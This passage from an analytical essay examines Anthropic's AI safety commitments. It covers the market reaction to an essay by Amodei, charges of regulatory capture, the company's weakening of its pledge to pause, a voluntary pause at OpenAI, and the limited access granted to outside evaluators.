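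Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, to $98.85. The company was worth around $1.3 trillion, so the rise added roughly $100 billion to its value, more than it had raised in the listing. Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell after Amodei wrote, in a passage about protecting model weights, that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own as a security measure and that Claude had sped up the work.

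But one morning's trading cannot show why Amodei wrote the essay, or even that the essay caused the whole rise. Scripps News reports that he acknowledged "costly delays" in launching models. A company that only wanted publicity could have issued the warning without postponing its next product, and would have had little reason to ask for a regulator that could stop its training runs.

The more serious accusation is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it, usually to keep out competitors. David Sacks accused Anthropic of this in 2025. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, made a similar argument about the November essay. He said that if only large laboratories could afford to follow the rules, the established companies would be able to write them and shut out everyone else. He also said that Amodei had given no thought to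 who would control the regulators.

Anthropic's June framework would exempt most small companies. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The waiting period would burden the leading developers most, since it applies only to models that advance the frontier. A rival catching up could keep using its own models while the leader waited.

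The rules could still protect the leading companies against a challenger just large enough to be covered. If compliance cost a hypothetical $50 million a year, it would take up 5% of a $1 billion research budget but only 0.25% of a $20 billion one. Congress could reduce this advantage by funding the tests or by phasing in the duties as a company grows.

The best evidence for regulatory capture comes from Anthropic's lobbying. A draft bill that the company had promoted in Congress, which leaked in October, would have overridden state AI laws. A senior Anthropic lobbyist then promised to revise it, according to UA.News. In November Amodei wrote that federal law should set a minimum that states are free to exceed. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI still thinks the company lobbies for minimal oversight, whatever its chief executive writes in his essays.

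UA.News also cites the economist Alex Tabarrok, who responds to the charge of regulatory capture by saying that capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, whereas the public is arguing openly about AI and distrusts the industry. That public attention makes capture less likely, but a leaked draft is an example of the private work he describes. Legislators can test the charge by comparing Anthropic's proposed amendments with its five principles. They don't need to determine Amodei's motives, because a rule that lets outsiders block dangerous models would restrain Anthropic whatever he hoped to gain from it.

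### Pledges under competition

In his August letter, Sanders quoted Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause. The company had already dropped that promise in a new version of its policy, effective 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic argued in its defence that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while less careful ones continued. The argument is reasonable, and O'Leary and Clayton apply versions of it to countries. It also means that the pledge is weakest when the race is closest. Amodei himself says the American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so the condition for pausing may seldom be met. That condition is hard to reconcile with his assurance in November, which did not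 mention a lead, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) had offered a more sympathetic view of changing pledges. Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, described company commitments as early versions of a product, often vague and openly marked as preliminary, which companies should revise as they learn. Traditional methods might take decades to mature. That is a good reason to change a test that turns out to measure the wrong thing, but the February change made safety depend on a competitor's position, which no discovery about risk required.

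In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called "a real competitive cost", and halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic delayed its next model in November without waiting for Google to do the same. Competition evidently does not rule out every voluntary delay, though each company chose how long its delay would last.

Both companies have only partly kept their promise to admit outside evaluators. They let evaluators in, but Mowshowitz writes that neither has given them the full access an employee has, because the companies have intellectual property to protect. Diario TI reports that Anthropic withheld much of the evidence behind METR's findings for commercial reasons. An evaluator who cannot publish the evidence may still reassure a regulator, but the public cannot check the conclusion.

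Amodei thinks competition can also improve behaviour. He tells recruits who choose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to say so to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Altman, for example, matched Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators on the day it was made. But a company gives up much less by accepting evaluators than by pausing for a long time, so this is weak evidence that rivals would also match a pause.

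Häggström wants companies to stop unilaterally and use their example to raise awareness, a position known as SURA. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever others do. This argument is hard to rebut if a company's own model is the most likely cause of disaster. But if a rival would soon build an equally dangerous model, stopping would mainly clear the company's conscience and briefly delay the danger, unless the company's example changed the rival's behaviour or led to a law.

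Amodei no longer asks the public to rely on pledges. He writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" and that only law can make every company comply. Unless Congress acts first, Anthropic alone will decide in January whether its safety work justifies a longer delay. It now has public shareholders, and Google's newer models are already on the market.
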